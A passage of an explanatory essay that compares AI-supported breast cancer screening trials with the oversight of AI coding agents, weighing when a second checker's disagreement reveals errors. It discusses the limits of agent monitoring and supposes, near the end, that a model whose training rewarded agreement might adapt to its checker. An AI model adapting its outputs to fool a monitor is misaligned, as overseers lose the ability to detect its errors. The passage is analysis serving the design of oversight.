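AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Ordinary screening might have found many of them in the next round, when they could have been harder to treat, but others might never have caused trouble. The higher sensitivity comes mainly from these extra cancers, which count as successes whether or not they would have caused harm. The expert panel sees finding them early as a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Counting the cancers found at the next screening would help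 to show whether the panel is right.

MASAI is also the most independent of the large trials, with funding from Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity. Lunit helped fund ScreenTrustCAD, and researchers from Vara and Google worked on the studies of their companies' programs. The results are broadly consistent in showing that AI can take over much of the reading without loss of accuracy, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain them all.

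### What an agent's operator would be missing

Disagreement is unusually easy to interpret in screening because every reader looks at the same images and answers the same question, whether to recall the woman. Two coding agents given the same task, however, may write different programs that both work, or very different programs that share the same wrong assumption. Comparing their output would produce many disagreements where neither agent had made an error. Claude Code's automated check covers only whether the user authorised an action, which is closer to the conditions of screening but leaves most of the work unchecked.

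The people who settle the disputes are also specialists. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years' experience, whereas a user who asks an agent to build a website may not know whether its database settings are safe. Even specialists made enough mistakes to matter. When Warren and colleagues' arbitrators re-examined cases with two human readings and no AI, they dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found.

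Radiologists can take time over a decision because the scan does not change in the meantime, but an AI agent halfway through a task may have no safe way to wait. In the London test, the first human reading came a median of two days after the scan, and the AI result in about 18 minutes. A mistaken recall is unpleasant and costs money, but further tests usually correct it within weeks.

The later diagnosis is perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce. Without it, the London researchers would have known that arbitrators overruled the AI thousands of times, but not which 93 of those decisions were wrong about a woman with cancer. Few companies recheck an agent's undisputed work three years later, and a subtle error in a report may never be found. Unlike with patients, though, a team can plant known errors in a copy of the files and run the agent again.

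A tumour also doesn't adapt to the readers' decisions, whereas an AI model might if its training rewarded agreement. Even so, new X-ray machines helped to disrupt a carefully chosen threshold. An agent's developer may replace the model several times a year, and each replacement could change both the model's errors and how often a second signal detects them.
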